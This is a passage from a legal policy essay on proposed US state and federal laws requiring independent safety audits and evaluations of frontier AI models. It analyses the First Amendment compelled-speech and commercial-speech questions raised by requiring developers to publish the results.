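Legislators could still fix these problems because the bill is not finished. According to the bill history in *An Act relative to economic development in the commonwealth* (Massachusetts General Court, 2026), the House passed its version 148 to 2 on July 8. The Senate replaced the whole text with its own on July 24, the House rejected the replacement on July 30, and each chamber named three members to a conference committee to negotiate a single text. The House version contains no frontier AI provisions, so the Senate's would survive only if the House negotiators accepted them.

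Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions, is one of the Senate's three negotiators. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that the bill was still stuck in talks on December 3 and that the session ends on January 5, 2027, when unfinished bills die. Aaron Michlewitz, the House's budget chief and one of its negotiators, said that lawmakers might not finish all 12 of the bills then in conference, but the Senate's budget chief, Michael Rodrigues, was optimistic.

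The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a proposal that could set a new standard for AI regulation. Anthropic supports the evaluations, while Google and OpenAI oppose them. Anthropic already publishes risk reports and lets METR review them, so the mandate would be less of a burden for it than for a competitor starting from nothing. That may help explain its position, though it doesn't make the proposal any worse.

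OpenAI sent letters to the conference committee and Finegold on August 18 and 19 urging Massachusetts to copy Illinois, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), a newsletter summary of a story in The Information. The company's main complaint is in the headline of Ryan (2026), *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*. That complaint fits OpenAI's strategy of "reverse federalism", which works only if the states adopt more or less the same law.

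The complaint about confusion is fairly weak. Nothing in the Massachusetts bill would prevent a developer from obeying the Illinois act, and the two audit clauses are so similar that one audit could probably satisfy both. The evaluations would be an added burden, and OpenAI would have a better argument against their frequency. Every large developer would need a full set three times a year, from a field that has few experienced evaluators and no settled methods. Evaluators rushing to meet each deadline might produce thinner reports than they would if they did one thorough evaluation a year.

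OpenAI also likened an Illinois-style audit to a car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to dismantling the engine. The comparison makes the evaluations sound destructive and excessive, but it doesn't fit the Illinois audit very well. A state car inspection tests the brakes and lights, while the Illinois auditor is closer to someone who checks whether the owner followed a maintenance schedule the owner wrote. Running cyberattack tests on a model is much more like testing the brakes, and it leaves the model intact. The comparison works better as a complaint about secrecy, because an evaluator with access to unreleased models and unredacted documents would learn things about a developer's methods that inspecting a finished product would not reveal.

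### California's Assure Act

California may soon consider a more intrusive mandate. On December 7, 2026, the first day of the new legislative session, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act, or Assure Act, as AB 1. Two advocacy groups, Secure AI Project and Encode AI, are co-sponsors, according to Bauer-Kahan's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026). The bill would place third-party safety auditors inside major AI companies and extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). It would also let state officials halt the training of a model in an emergency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms*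 (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. After reading the bill's text, Mowshowitz (2026, *RTFB*) strongly endorses it, expecting legislators to fix its technical problems. He also notes that the Assembly's speaker, Robert Rivas, is a co-author, which makes the bill a more serious prospect than most at this stage. An auditor who works inside a company all year could notice a problem between formal reports, which neither the Illinois audit nor the Massachusetts evaluation is designed to do.

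### The FRONTIER Act

*Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist* (Moberg, 2026) reports that even Finegold thinks AI regulation should be a federal priority, though he wants states to act in the meantime. The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has posted the bill's text, dated July 22, on her House website. The bill would require two kinds of outside review, depending on the developer's size.

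The bill defines a large frontier developer as one that, over the past three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Such a developer would have to hire an independent auditor every year, starting one year after the law passed. The clause closely follows Illinois's, including the requirement to post a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, but it would expressly give the auditor access to the company's staff and systems as well as its documents. The Commerce Department would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a developer could not escape scrutiny by promising very little.

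The other review would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to retain an "independent verification organization" licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The verifier would assess whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate, including for models used only inside the company. It would report at least every six months, and more often if it thought the risks required it.

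The bill requires applicants for a verifier's license to submit the benchmarks and methods they plan to use, but it does not expressly order the verifier to test a model. Even so, a verifier probably could not judge safeguards against cyberattacks without trying to defeat them. In the terms used for Massachusetts, the verifier's work is closer to an evaluation than to an audit, because a company could keep every promise in its framework and still fail.

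To pass, a company must achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as levels at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. Suppose Larkfield's model speeds up drug research and also helps people break into hospital networks. The verifier would have to decide whether the lives that new drugs might save outweigh the chance of a disastrous attack. Two honest experts could easily disagree. Of all the findings these proposals would make public, this one would be the hardest for a government to defend as purely factual.

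The verifier would send its report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, and the company would have to post a summary and a redacted copy on its website within 30 days. But much of the process would stay private. If a verifier recommended changes, the company would have 14 days to describe what it will do, and the verifier would then have a week to tell the Under Secretary, but not the public, whether that is enough. If new evidence overturned an earlier favorable finding, the verifier would have to send a supplemental report within seven days, but the publication clause covers only the regular reports. The public could go on reading a favorable assessment for months after the verifier had withdrawn it.

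Who receives the full report could affect the bill's constitutional defense. Federal officials would receive the verifier's findings even if no one published them, so a developer could question what publication adds. The Massachusetts Senate bill does not send the full evaluation to any official, so its defenders could answer that only the public report would give anyone outside the company the results.

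The bill also addresses two complaints the trade associations made in Illinois. The first was that qualified auditors did not exist. Under the FRONTIER Act, the verification duty would not begin until a year after the Under Secretary licensed an organization with the capacity to do the work. The second was that nobody oversaw the auditors. A verifier would lose its license if it stopped being independent, or if models it had approved turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. In exchange, it would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A verifier worried about its license would have a reason to err on the side of strictness, and developers would have to post the results.

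Penalties would reach $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation, so a company that refused to post a report for a month could owe around $30 million. That is far more than the maximum in Illinois or Massachusetts. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development or use.

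### Which state laws Congress would displace

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. The auditing clause would cover the Illinois audit and the Massachusetts evaluation, and the disclosure clause would cover the frameworks and transparency reports that California and New York require. States could still regulate companies that use AI systems, protect minors, set rules for their own purchases of AI and apply general laws that do not target AI developers. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal reports and sue developers for violating the federal law.

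Illinois might argue that the word "new" limits the bill to duties that states impose after Congress acts. But a ban on enforcing state laws, as well as on adopting them, suggests that the drafters meant to reach existing statutes too. The California law at issue in *xAI v. Bonta* would probably survive either way, because it makes developers describe their training data in general, and the bill displaces rules about training only where they relate to catastrophic risk. Passing the FRONTIER Act would therefore not necessarily end that case.

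Obernolte and Trahan had released a discussion draft of a different bill, the Great American AI Act, in June. It would create a federal framework and, for three years after enactment, displace state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The FRONTIER Act covers a narrower set of laws but has no end date. States that wanted to require their own evaluations might prefer the draft, since they would only have to wait out the three years. As of early December, nobody had formally introduced the draft. Newsweek says that, as written, it could conflict with some of California's new proposals for testing and controlling AI development, and the Massachusetts evaluations would be vulnerable for the same reason. Some Democrats and advocacy groups complained that the draft would not rein in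 AI companies, and Trahan answered them in an interview described in WBUR's *Rep. Lori Trahan is working across the aisle on AI regulation* (2026).

A federal law would settle which government sets the rules, but companies could still object that it compels speech. If Illinois cannot constitutionally force Larkfield to post an outsider's report, neither can Congress, unless it shows a stronger justification or writes a better law.

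### The executive branch

Federal testing of frontier models has so far depended on developers' consent. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the government's AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to new models before and after release. The evaluation framework the administration adopted in 2026 is also voluntary, so it compels no speech. Critics complain that the government does not publish the results.

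The administration has been more hostile toward state mandates. President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025, before Illinois passed its audit law. The order directs the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considers too burdensome, including any that might force developers to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment. It also creates an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and asks the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

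The order tells officials to look for disclosure laws that violate the First Amendment. It does not treat every compelled disclosure as unconstitutional, and to find a violation officials would have to apply the same tests as a judge. It also does not invalidate any state law, because a president cannot do that alone. The order matters more as a sign of which side the federal government might take. A developer that sued over the Massachusetts evaluations could hope for the Justice Department's support.

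That has already happened once, in Colorado. xAI sued the state in April 2026 over SB 24-205, a law against discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as whom to hire or lend to. The law requires developers, among other things, to publish a statement on how they manage the risk of discrimination, and xAI argued that the law violated its freedom of speech. The Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side but relied on the Equal Protection Clause, objecting that Colorado made companies guard against unintended disparities by race and sex while exempting efforts to increase diversity. That argument would not much help a developer fighting a publication mandate in Illinois or Massachusetts, because the laws on frontier models there draw no such distinctions.

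The department's position could also become awkward if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act. The department normally defends federal statutes in court, so the same lawyers might have to argue that the government may force a developer to publish a verifier's opinion of its safeguards.

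## Whose speech a published evaluation is

The compelled-speech objection assumes that a publication mandate makes the developer speak. That is plainly true when the company has to describe its own product, but less clear when an outsider writes the description. The proposals differ on who writes the evaluation and who publishes it.

Suppose an evaluator tries to get Larkfield's model to help break into a hospital network and finds that "the safeguards failed in 12 of 100 attempts". A legislature could require Larkfield to write and post a summary of that finding, or to post the evaluator's own report. It could require the evaluator to publish the report and Larkfield to link to it. It could also have the government publish the report, or have a regulator receive it and keep it confidential. Larkfield's claim that the state is forcing it to speak would differ across these cases, even though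 the finding is the same.

### The developer writes a summary

If Larkfield has to write the summary, Larkfield is the speaker and the law compels it to speak. Illinois requires such a summary of each audit.

The truth of the finding doesn't help the state much. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court considered a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors, before asking for money, what share of their past year's collections had reached the charities. The state argued that being made to state a fact is different from being made to salute a flag. The Court answered that compelling either a fact or an opinion burdens speech, and that a donor who hears an unflattering percentage may shut the door before hearing about the cause. The Free Speech Center's *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* summarizes the result as a high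 standard for rules that affect fundraisers' speech. A state defending a summary of an AI evaluation would reply that asking for charity gets more protection than selling software. That argument concerns which legal test applies and doesn't show that Larkfield isn't speaking.

Larkfield would at least choose the words. It could write that its safeguards held in 88 of 100 attempts and that an expert needed most of a day to cause each failure, but it could not stay silent. In 1894 the Georgia Supreme Court struck down a law that made employers give dismissed workers a letter explaining the dismissal, even though the employers wrote the letters. The court held that freedom of speech includes "the correlative liberty of silence". Eugene Volokh, in *The Law of Compelled Speech*, identifies this law as the first state statute struck down on free-speech grounds.

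### The developer posts the evaluator's report

If Larkfield posts the full report, the evaluator is speaking and the law compels Larkfield to carry the message. Illinois requires this for audits too. The outcomes of the Supreme Court's cases on carrying other people's messages have depended on how the carrier was already using the space.

Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility, sent more than three million customers a newsletter with their monthly bills. The newsletter mixed political editorials with tips on saving energy. The state's utilities commission ordered the company to let a consumer group use the spare room in the envelopes four times a year. The Supreme Court threw out that order in *Pacific Gas and Electric v. Public Utilities Commission* (1986). Justice Powell, writing for four justices, found that the commission had favored the group because it opposed the company,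 and that the company might feel it had to answer whatever the group wrote. A disclaimer would stop customers from thinking the company had written the insert, but it would not remove that pressure to respond.

Larkfield would feel the same pressure if it had to post "12 of 100" on the website where it advertises its safeguards. The rest of the comparison is less favorable to Larkfield. The consumer group could have used the envelopes to endorse political candidates, while an evaluator must stick to the subjects in the statute. Larkfield also picks the evaluator, and the evaluator may well conclude that the safeguards work. Powell distinguished the commission's order from routine legal notices and wrote that states have "substantial leeway" in deciding what businesses must disclose.

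Justice Marshall supplied the fifth vote on the narrower ground that the group's pages took up limited space in the envelope that the company would have used for its own. Larkfield, by contrast, can post a 200-page evaluation on its website without deleting anything.

The law schools in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) lost a similar argument. They objected to the military's exclusion of openly gay people, but Congress made their universities' federal funding depend on giving military recruiters the same access as other employers. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a school is not speaking when it hosts interviews. Schools that sent e-mails or handed out flyers for other recruiters had to do the same for the military. The Court accepted that this was compelled speech, but called it "plainly incidental" to a rule about conduct.

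SCOTUSblog's *Early Thoughts on Rumsfeld v. FAIR (Commentary)* calls the Court's attempt to distinguish the utility case the least persuasive part of the opinion. The distinction is narrow, since a recruiter's visit can undercut a school's message about discrimination much as a critic's insert can undercut a utility's newsletter.

In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court tried to find a common rule in these cases. Florida and Texas had restricted how large social media platforms could remove or demote users' posts. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that a duty to carry someone else's speech raises a First Amendment problem only if the carrier is engaged in its own expression and the duty would alter or disrupt that expression. A company may be expressing itself in one part of its business and not in another.

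So a court would have to consider where the report appears. Larkfield might arrange research papers, test results and essays on a safety page to persuade readers that it is careful. That page looks much like the utility's newsletter, and a hostile report there would change its message. A plain page of regulatory filings is more like the room where the recruiter sits. Legislators could improve the law's chances in court by letting developers post the report on such a page. The Massachusetts Senate's *Text of amendment (471)* (2026) works against this for audits, because it requires developers to post the report "conspicuously".

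*Moody* also limits the reasons a state can give. The majority held that government may not force private speakers to present views they don't want to present in order to improve the balance of public debate. If a sponsor says that the public hears too much optimism from AI companies and needs a counterweight, Larkfield could use that statement to challenge the law. It would be much safer for the sponsor to say that the law is meant to prevent attacks on hospitals.

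### The evaluator publishes and the developer links

Under the Massachusetts evaluation clause, the evaluator speaks in its own name on its own website. The law compels the evaluator to publish and the developer to post a link. A developer such as Larkfield might label that link only "Independent evaluation, March 2028", without mentioning failed safeguards.

A link resembles the notices in *FAIR* that told students where to find a recruiter. But it also resembles the notice in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra*, in which pregnancy centers had to tell women that California offered free or low-cost services, including abortion, and give a telephone number. The Supreme Court treated that notice as compelled speech, partly because the centers existed to discourage abortion and the notice told women how to get one. Larkfield could make a similar, though less dramatic,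 complaint about having to send customers to a report that its product is unsafe.

Massachusetts would probably argue that the link is incidental to its testing rules, as the e-mails were incidental to the rule about recruiters. Larkfield could answer that publication is the main purpose of the clause, since an evaluation has almost no other direct consequence. The legislature could avoid the argument, with very little loss to the public, by dropping the link and having the Attorney General list the evaluations on the office's website.

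The evaluator might object to its own duty to publish. Unlike Larkfield, it can turn the job down, but choosing a regulated occupation does not by itself give up the right to object. The fundraisers in *Riley* had also chosen a regulated occupation, and they won. However, the state was interrupting their own pitch, whereas an evaluator writes reports for a living and reaches its own conclusions.

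*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013) concerned groups that took federal money to fight AIDS abroad. The Supreme Court held that the government could define the work it was funding, but could not make the groups adopt a policy opposing prostitution as a condition of funding. If courts reasoned the same way about evaluators, a state could require them to cover every type of catastrophic risk and publish the results, but could not dictate their findings or make them endorse its AI policy. An evaluator would have a plausible complaint if the law required it to give a single risk grade that it thought was misleading.

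### The government publishes

If the state receives the report and posts it, the state is speaking to the public. The First Amendment does not restrict the government's own speech, and nobody has to repeat the finding to Larkfield's customers. The law still compels someone to deliver the report, but delivering it to an agency is a much smaller burden than advertising its contents.

In *Riley*, the Court said that North Carolina could publish the detailed financial forms fundraisers already filed, without making anyone recite them to donors. In the pregnancy-center case, it similarly suggested that California run its own information campaign. If a court applies heightened scrutiny to an order requiring Larkfield to post a report, Larkfield could cite these passages as some of its best evidence that the order is unnecessary.

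That is awkward for Illinois, because two state offices already receive the same redacted audit report that the developer has to post, and either could put it online at almost no cost. Illinois could also lose little if a judge struck down the developer's duty to post. The state could apparently publish its own copy, since the act's exemption from the freedom-of-information law covers only unredacted reports.

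Officials may also add their own criticism. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that officials can share their views and criticize particular beliefs, but cannot coerce third parties into punishing speech on their behalf. Larkfield would have little constitutional ground to object if a state official called "12 of 100" alarming, though its complaint about lost trade secrets would remain.

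Readers might trust the report less if it appeared on a government website, and officials might delay a report that embarrassed a favored company. A law could reduce that risk by setting a publication deadline and forbidding officials to edit the findings.

### The report goes only to a regulator

A report that stays with a regulator has no public audience. The law compels either the evaluator or the developer to tell the government about the 12 failures. The European code relies mainly on this kind of reporting, and Illinois uses it for developers' summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

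A reporting requirement can face First Amendment scrutiny even if the reports are confidential. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe a case in which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, blocked a California requirement that online businesses report on the risks their products posed to children. The reports were for the Attorney General and the statute kept them confidential, but the court still applied strict scrutiny because businesses had to "opine" on the harm from online content. A regulator's order that Larkfield write a candid assessment of its own dangers is therefore more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than an order to hand over an evaluator's report.

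In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to file the names of their major donors confidentially with the Attorney General. But that ruling rested on the donors' freedom of association, and a model's test results do not reveal who belongs to or supports an organization.

### Paying for criticism

A law might require a developer to pay for the evaluation but not to publish it. Larkfield could then object that the law makes it finance an attack on its own product.

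The mushroom company United Foods won with an argument of that kind. A federal program charged mushroom handlers up to one cent a pound and spent most of the money on advertisements for mushrooms in general, but United Foods wanted to tell customers that its brand was better. In *United States v. United Foods* (2001), the Supreme Court held the charge unconstitutional. Four years earlier, in *Glickman v. Wileman Brothers & Elliott*, it had allowed a similar charge for fruit advertising because fruit growers already had to market their crops jointly under detailed federal rules. The mushroom program consisted almost entirely of advertising, and the Court noted that it had never upheld a compelled subsidy where the "principal object is speech itself".

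The U.S. Supreme Court reached a third result in *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005), holding that cattle producers could be required to help pay for beef advertisements because the advertisements were the government's own speech. Federal officials controlled the message and could reject any word of it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Farm Product "Check-off" Programs*, federal appeals courts had previously rejected the government-speech argument for beef, pork and dairy.

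A state could not easily use the beef ruling to defend payments to an independent evaluator. The evaluator is valuable because no official approves its words. If the Attorney General could rewrite a finding such as "12 of 100", the report might count as government speech, but the evaluation would no longer be independent.

The state would do better to argue that Larkfield is paying for testing. Most of the money goes to the specialists who spend weeks attacking the model, and the report records what they learned. Companies pay for financial audits, safety certificates and environmental tests on the same basis. Powell's opinion in the utility case also helps the state. It accepted that California might charge the utility for the reasonable expenses of groups representing the public in rate proceedings, even though the state could not make the utility mail those groups' literature.

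Under *United Foods*, a lighter law that relies only on publicity may be easier to challenge than a heavier one that regulates what developers do. Justice Breyer argued in dissent that the majority had penalized the less intrusive kind of regulation. Because a verifier's findings under the FRONTIER Act could lead to a model's suspension, a developer's payment under that Act would be much harder to describe as a charge for speech than a payment for a Massachusetts evaluation. The Court became more suspicious of compelled subsidies in *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), which ended compulsory fees for public-sector unions, though a fee to a union that bargains with the government differs greatly from a payment under a testing contract.

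Massachusetts has partly protected itself on this point by allowing another source of funding. If the state paid evaluators from general taxes, the objection would no longer apply.

### Evaluators' right to publish

An evaluator also has a First Amendment right to speak, and a state that forbade it to publish a result such as "12 of 100" would have to justify the ban. A contract is the more common obstacle to publication, because courts can usually enforce a promise of silence. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), newspapers named a political source to whom their reporters had promised anonymity. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect the newspapers from a claim for breaking that promise, because the law on promises applied to everyone and not only to the press.

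In Massachusetts, a confidentiality term that banned the report outright would contradict the evaluator's duty to publish, so a court would probably refuse to enforce it. Terms about what the evaluator may tell journalists afterward are harder to judge. The Illinois auditor is in a weaker position because the developer publishes the report. If Larkfield cut "12 of 100" from a report without a good reason, its contract with the auditor might prevent the auditor from telling anyone.

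An outsider who tests a public product has made no such agreement but may have accepted the product's terms of service. X Corp., the owner of the social network formerly called Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate after the nonprofit reported a rise in hate speech on the platform. X alleged that researchers had broken its terms by collecting public posts and that their reports cost it millions when advertisers left. According to SHOOTonline, Judge Charles Breyer asked at a hearing how the group could have broken the rules simply by reporting on posts that anyone could read. Breyer dismissed the case in 2024, and X appealed. MediaPost's *Hate Speech Researchers Fight Musk Bid To Revive Suit* reports that the center argued that free-speech protections barred the claims.

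The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal in September 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that one judge questioned the claim for contract damages and another doubted that X could hold the center and a second nonprofit liable for publishing true information. The court had apparently not ruled by early December, and judges' questions at a hearing do not reliably predict a decision.

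The case matters for AI because developers' terms often forbid attempts to get around safeguards. If an unpaid researcher tried to get around the safeguards on Larkfield's public model and reported 12 successes, Larkfield could close the account. It might also try to recover the revenue it lost when customers read the report and left, and X has raised a similar question about whether a company can do that. A win for X would make uninvited testing riskier and leave the public more dependent on evaluations that developers have agreed to or that the law requires.

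Legislators could also avoid compelling anyone to publish by protecting the evaluator's right to do so. A law could require Larkfield to give a qualified evaluator access and make any contract term that suppresses the evaluator's findings unenforceable, except to protect trade secrets and public safety. The evaluator could then decide whether to publish. The federal Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 similarly voids standard contract terms that stop individuals from reviewing a product. Larkfield would lose some control over its contracts but would not have to say anything. However, an evaluator hoping for more work from Larkfield might choose not to publish.

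### Which designs weaken the objection

| Who publishes "12 of 100" | Who speaks | Whom the law compels | Closest cases | Does the law compel the developer to speak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, in its own summary | Developer | Developer | *Riley* | Yes |
| The developer, by posting the evaluator's report | Evaluator | Developer, as carrier | *Pacific Gas*, *FAIR*, *Moody* | Probably, especially on a page it uses to make its own case |
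| The evaluator, with a link from the developer | Evaluator | Evaluator to publish; developer to link | *FAIR*, the pregnancy-center case | Only through the link |
| The government | Government | Whoever must deliver the report | *Riley*, *Johanns* | Not to the public |
| Nobody; a regulator keeps it | Evaluator or developer, to the regulator | Whoever must report | The Ninth Circuit's ruling on children's risk reports | Only if it must write the assessment itself |

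Illinois has chosen the two designs most vulnerable to the compelled-speech objection, and the developer's summary of the audit report is the more vulnerable of the two. A court could strike down the summary requirement and leave the rest of the audit clause in force. The public could still read the report itself and would lose only the developer's version of it. The Massachusetts evaluation clause is much better protected, but the state would still have to defend requiring the developer's own risk report under one of the three tests.

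## When a required report is commercial speech

If a mandate requires Larkfield to summarize or post an evaluation, the state will want the court to classify the report as commercial speech. Otherwise the mandate faces strict scrutiny and will probably fail.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and Oregon, has recently ruled on three disclosure laws. It blocked two after classifying the required reports as noncommercial speech, and upheld the third after classifying its reports as commercial. But a commercial classification doesn't guarantee that a law will be upheld. Before the appeal in the third case, the trial judge had also classified the reports as commercial but struck down the requirement.

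### From advertisements to information for buyers

The Supreme Court built the category of commercial speech around advertising. Youngs Drug Products, a contraceptive maker, wanted to mail unsolicited flyers and pamphlets to the public, but federal law banned mailing unsolicited contraceptive advertisements. Some of the pamphlets discussed venereal disease and family planning, so Youngs argued that they deserved full First Amendment protection.

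In *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), the Court started from the "core notion" of commercial speech, speech that does no more than propose a transaction. Youngs's pamphlets did more than that, but the Court still classified them as commercial because they referred to particular products, Youngs conceded that they were advertisements, and it had an economic motive for mailing them. The Court added that speech can be commercial without having all three features. Youngs still won, because the ban on mailing the pamphlets failed the *Central Hudson* test.

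A compelled safety report fits *Bolger* badly because Larkfield would post "12 of 100" to comply with the law, not to attract customers. But companies don't print cigarette warnings to attract customers either, and courts routinely treat compulsory warnings and nutrition labels as commercial speech.

The Ninth Circuit has asked whether a required disclosure informs the parties to an "actual or potential" transaction. It applied the commercial-speech rules to a Berkeley ordinance that made phone shops warn customers about radiation guidelines, and to a San Francisco rule that made landlords give tenants the contact details of tenants' organizations before buyout negotiations. Each city wanted people to know more about a deal before deciding whether to accept it.

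### Two California laws that failed

California's AB 587 required large social media companies to report to the state on how they moderated content. They had to say whether and how they defined hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. X Corp. sued, and the trial judge let the law stand under *Zauderer*.

The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). It accepted that a platform's existing terms of service and moderation policies may be commercial speech, since they tell users what service they are getting. But it thought the state's list of categories also made each company take a position on heated political questions by explaining what it counts as racism or why it leaves some extremist posts up. The court classified the reports as noncommercial speech and applied strict scrutiny.

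In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the children's-risk case that Sokhansanj and Arnold describe, the Ninth Circuit again applied strict scrutiny. The law required a business to write a report before offering a new online feature that children were likely to use, identifying any risk of "material detriment" to children from its data practices. The court objected that this made businesses give opinions on what harms children, "disconnected from any economic transaction", and so enlisted them as censors for the state.

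The Massachusetts risk report looks uncomfortably similar, because it would make Larkfield identify the catastrophic risks from its own models and judge how serious they are. However, the children's law was largely about exposure to harmful content, which is speech, while a model that breaks into a hospital network is a dangerous product in a more ordinary sense. A court that focused on the word "opine" might disregard that difference.

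### Oregon's drug-price reports

The Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (Koh and Bea, 2025). Judge Lucy Koh wrote for the majority, and Judge Carlos Bea dissented in part. The case concerned an Oregon law covering drugs that cost at least $100 for a month's supply and rose in price by 10 percent or more in the previous year. Manufacturers must report prices, sales revenue, profits, various costs and the factors behind the increase to a state agency. The agency asks for a narrative of "all major financial and nonfinancial factors" and publishes most of what it receives on its website. PhRMA, the drug industry's trade association, objected mainly to the narrative and also brought a property claim over trade secrets.

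Koh thought the *Bolger* factors made little sense for reports required by law. A company doesn't file such a report to sell anything, so applying the factors strictly would give the report more protection than an advertisement. If Oregon had instead ordered drugmakers to announce price increases in every television commercial, the order would probably count as a regulation of commercial speech, even though it would burden the companies far more than an annual form does.

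The majority relied on the test about actual or potential transactions. The reports gave economic facts about particular drugs that people could buy, and the legislature had said it wanted buyers to be able to negotiate discounts. The facts had no expressive meaning outside that setting, because nobody has a reason to discuss a drug's distribution costs apart from the drug. Hate speech is different because people argue about it whether or not they use social media. Koh concluded that a report is commercial speech when it is "closely tethered to the sale of a product" and helps consumers.

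Koh reasoned that the narrative did not make the report noncommercial, because a company can state which factors it considered, as a matter of history, without offering an opinion. Oregon's lawyer had told the court that a bare list of factors would be enough, such as supply costs, research costs and investors' returns. Koh also rejected the idea that a report is noncommercial because it reveals a company's internal decision-making, though she allowed that this might affect whether the report is "purely factual" under *Zauderer*. She did not choose between the two lower tests, because the law survived *Central Hudson*.

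Bea went through the law item by item. He accepted compulsory disclosure of prices, sales revenue and how long a drug had been on the market. But he thought a company's reasons for its prices went beyond the terms of any sale, and he would have applied strict scrutiny to the parts of the law that required those reasons and struck them down. A judge who took his approach to an AI evaluation might let the state publish the number of failed safeguards but object to the pages on why Larkfield thought the remaining risk was acceptable.

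Koh instead preferred to presume strict scrutiny only where a required report forces the filer to make a political or ideological statement, although she left open whether an earlier ruling allowed this approach. She explained *X Corp.* and *NetChoice* as cases of that kind. Companies file thousands of reports with the government, and agencies publish many of them. Makers of medical devices, for example, must tell the Food and Drug Administration about injuries, and the agency may release those reports. Because Koh's approach covers reports to a government agency, it would help a state that published Larkfield's evaluation itself, but not a state that ordered Larkfield to post it.

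### The petition to the Supreme Court

PhRMA has asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. In a brief filed in the xAI case, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) mistakenly refers to a pending application for a stay, which would have suspended the ruling. The application only asked for more time to file the petition, according to the docket in the Supreme Court case, now called *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day* (2026). Justice Kagan granted it in January 2026, and PhRMA filed the petition in February.

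According to SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day* (2026), the petition asks whether a reporting requirement is subject to intermediate scrutiny, and survives it, merely because it aims to correct "information asymmetries" about a product. Oregon replied in its *Brief in Opposition* (2026) that the Ninth Circuit applied settled law and that the appeals courts do not disagree.

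On June 22 the justices asked the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government in the Supreme Court, whether they should take the case. Morgan (2026), in *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, repeats an estimate that the Court hears 70 to 75 percent of the cases it asks about, which is probably far too high. In 2009, David Thompson and Melanie Wachtell, who studied several earlier terms, put the rate at about a third. Oregon can't count on the Solicitor General's support, since the administration has told its officials to look for state AI disclosure laws that violate the First Amendment.

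xAI joined in on PhRMA's side. In the company's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (Murphy, Burnham and colleagues, 2026), its lawyers argue that commercial speech means speech that proposes a transaction and nothing else. They add that the relaxed tests have no place where a company isn't already speaking. On that view nearly every compulsory report on a company's products would face strict scrutiny. They also complain that *Stolfi* has no stopping point, because almost any fact about a company might sway some customer. A car buyer would love to know whether the manufacturer privately thinks a rival's SUV is better.

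The complaint has some force, because Koh answered that the report must be close to a sale without saying how close. But xAI's rule is even harder to limit. Much ordinary regulation depends on companies reporting facts they would rather keep private, and few of those reports propose a transaction.

### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

*xAI v. Bonta* is about AB 2013, which applies to any generative AI system that Californians can use, whatever its size or danger. Its developer must post a "high-level summary" of the data used to train it. The summary has to cover twelve topics, including:

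- who supplied or owns the datasets, and roughly how many data points they contain
- whether they include personal information or material under copyright
- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- how they further the system's intended purpose
- whether the developer cleaned or modified them, and why
- whether it used synthetic data, meaning data generated for training

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued around the time the law took effect in January 2026. It argued that the law compelled noncommercial speech and exposed trade secrets. It also accused California of trying to influence what its models say by targeting the data that goes into them, and pointed to a passage in the legislative record about "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases". The company asked for a preliminary injunction, an order suspending the law while the case continued, and for that it had to show that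 it would probably win.

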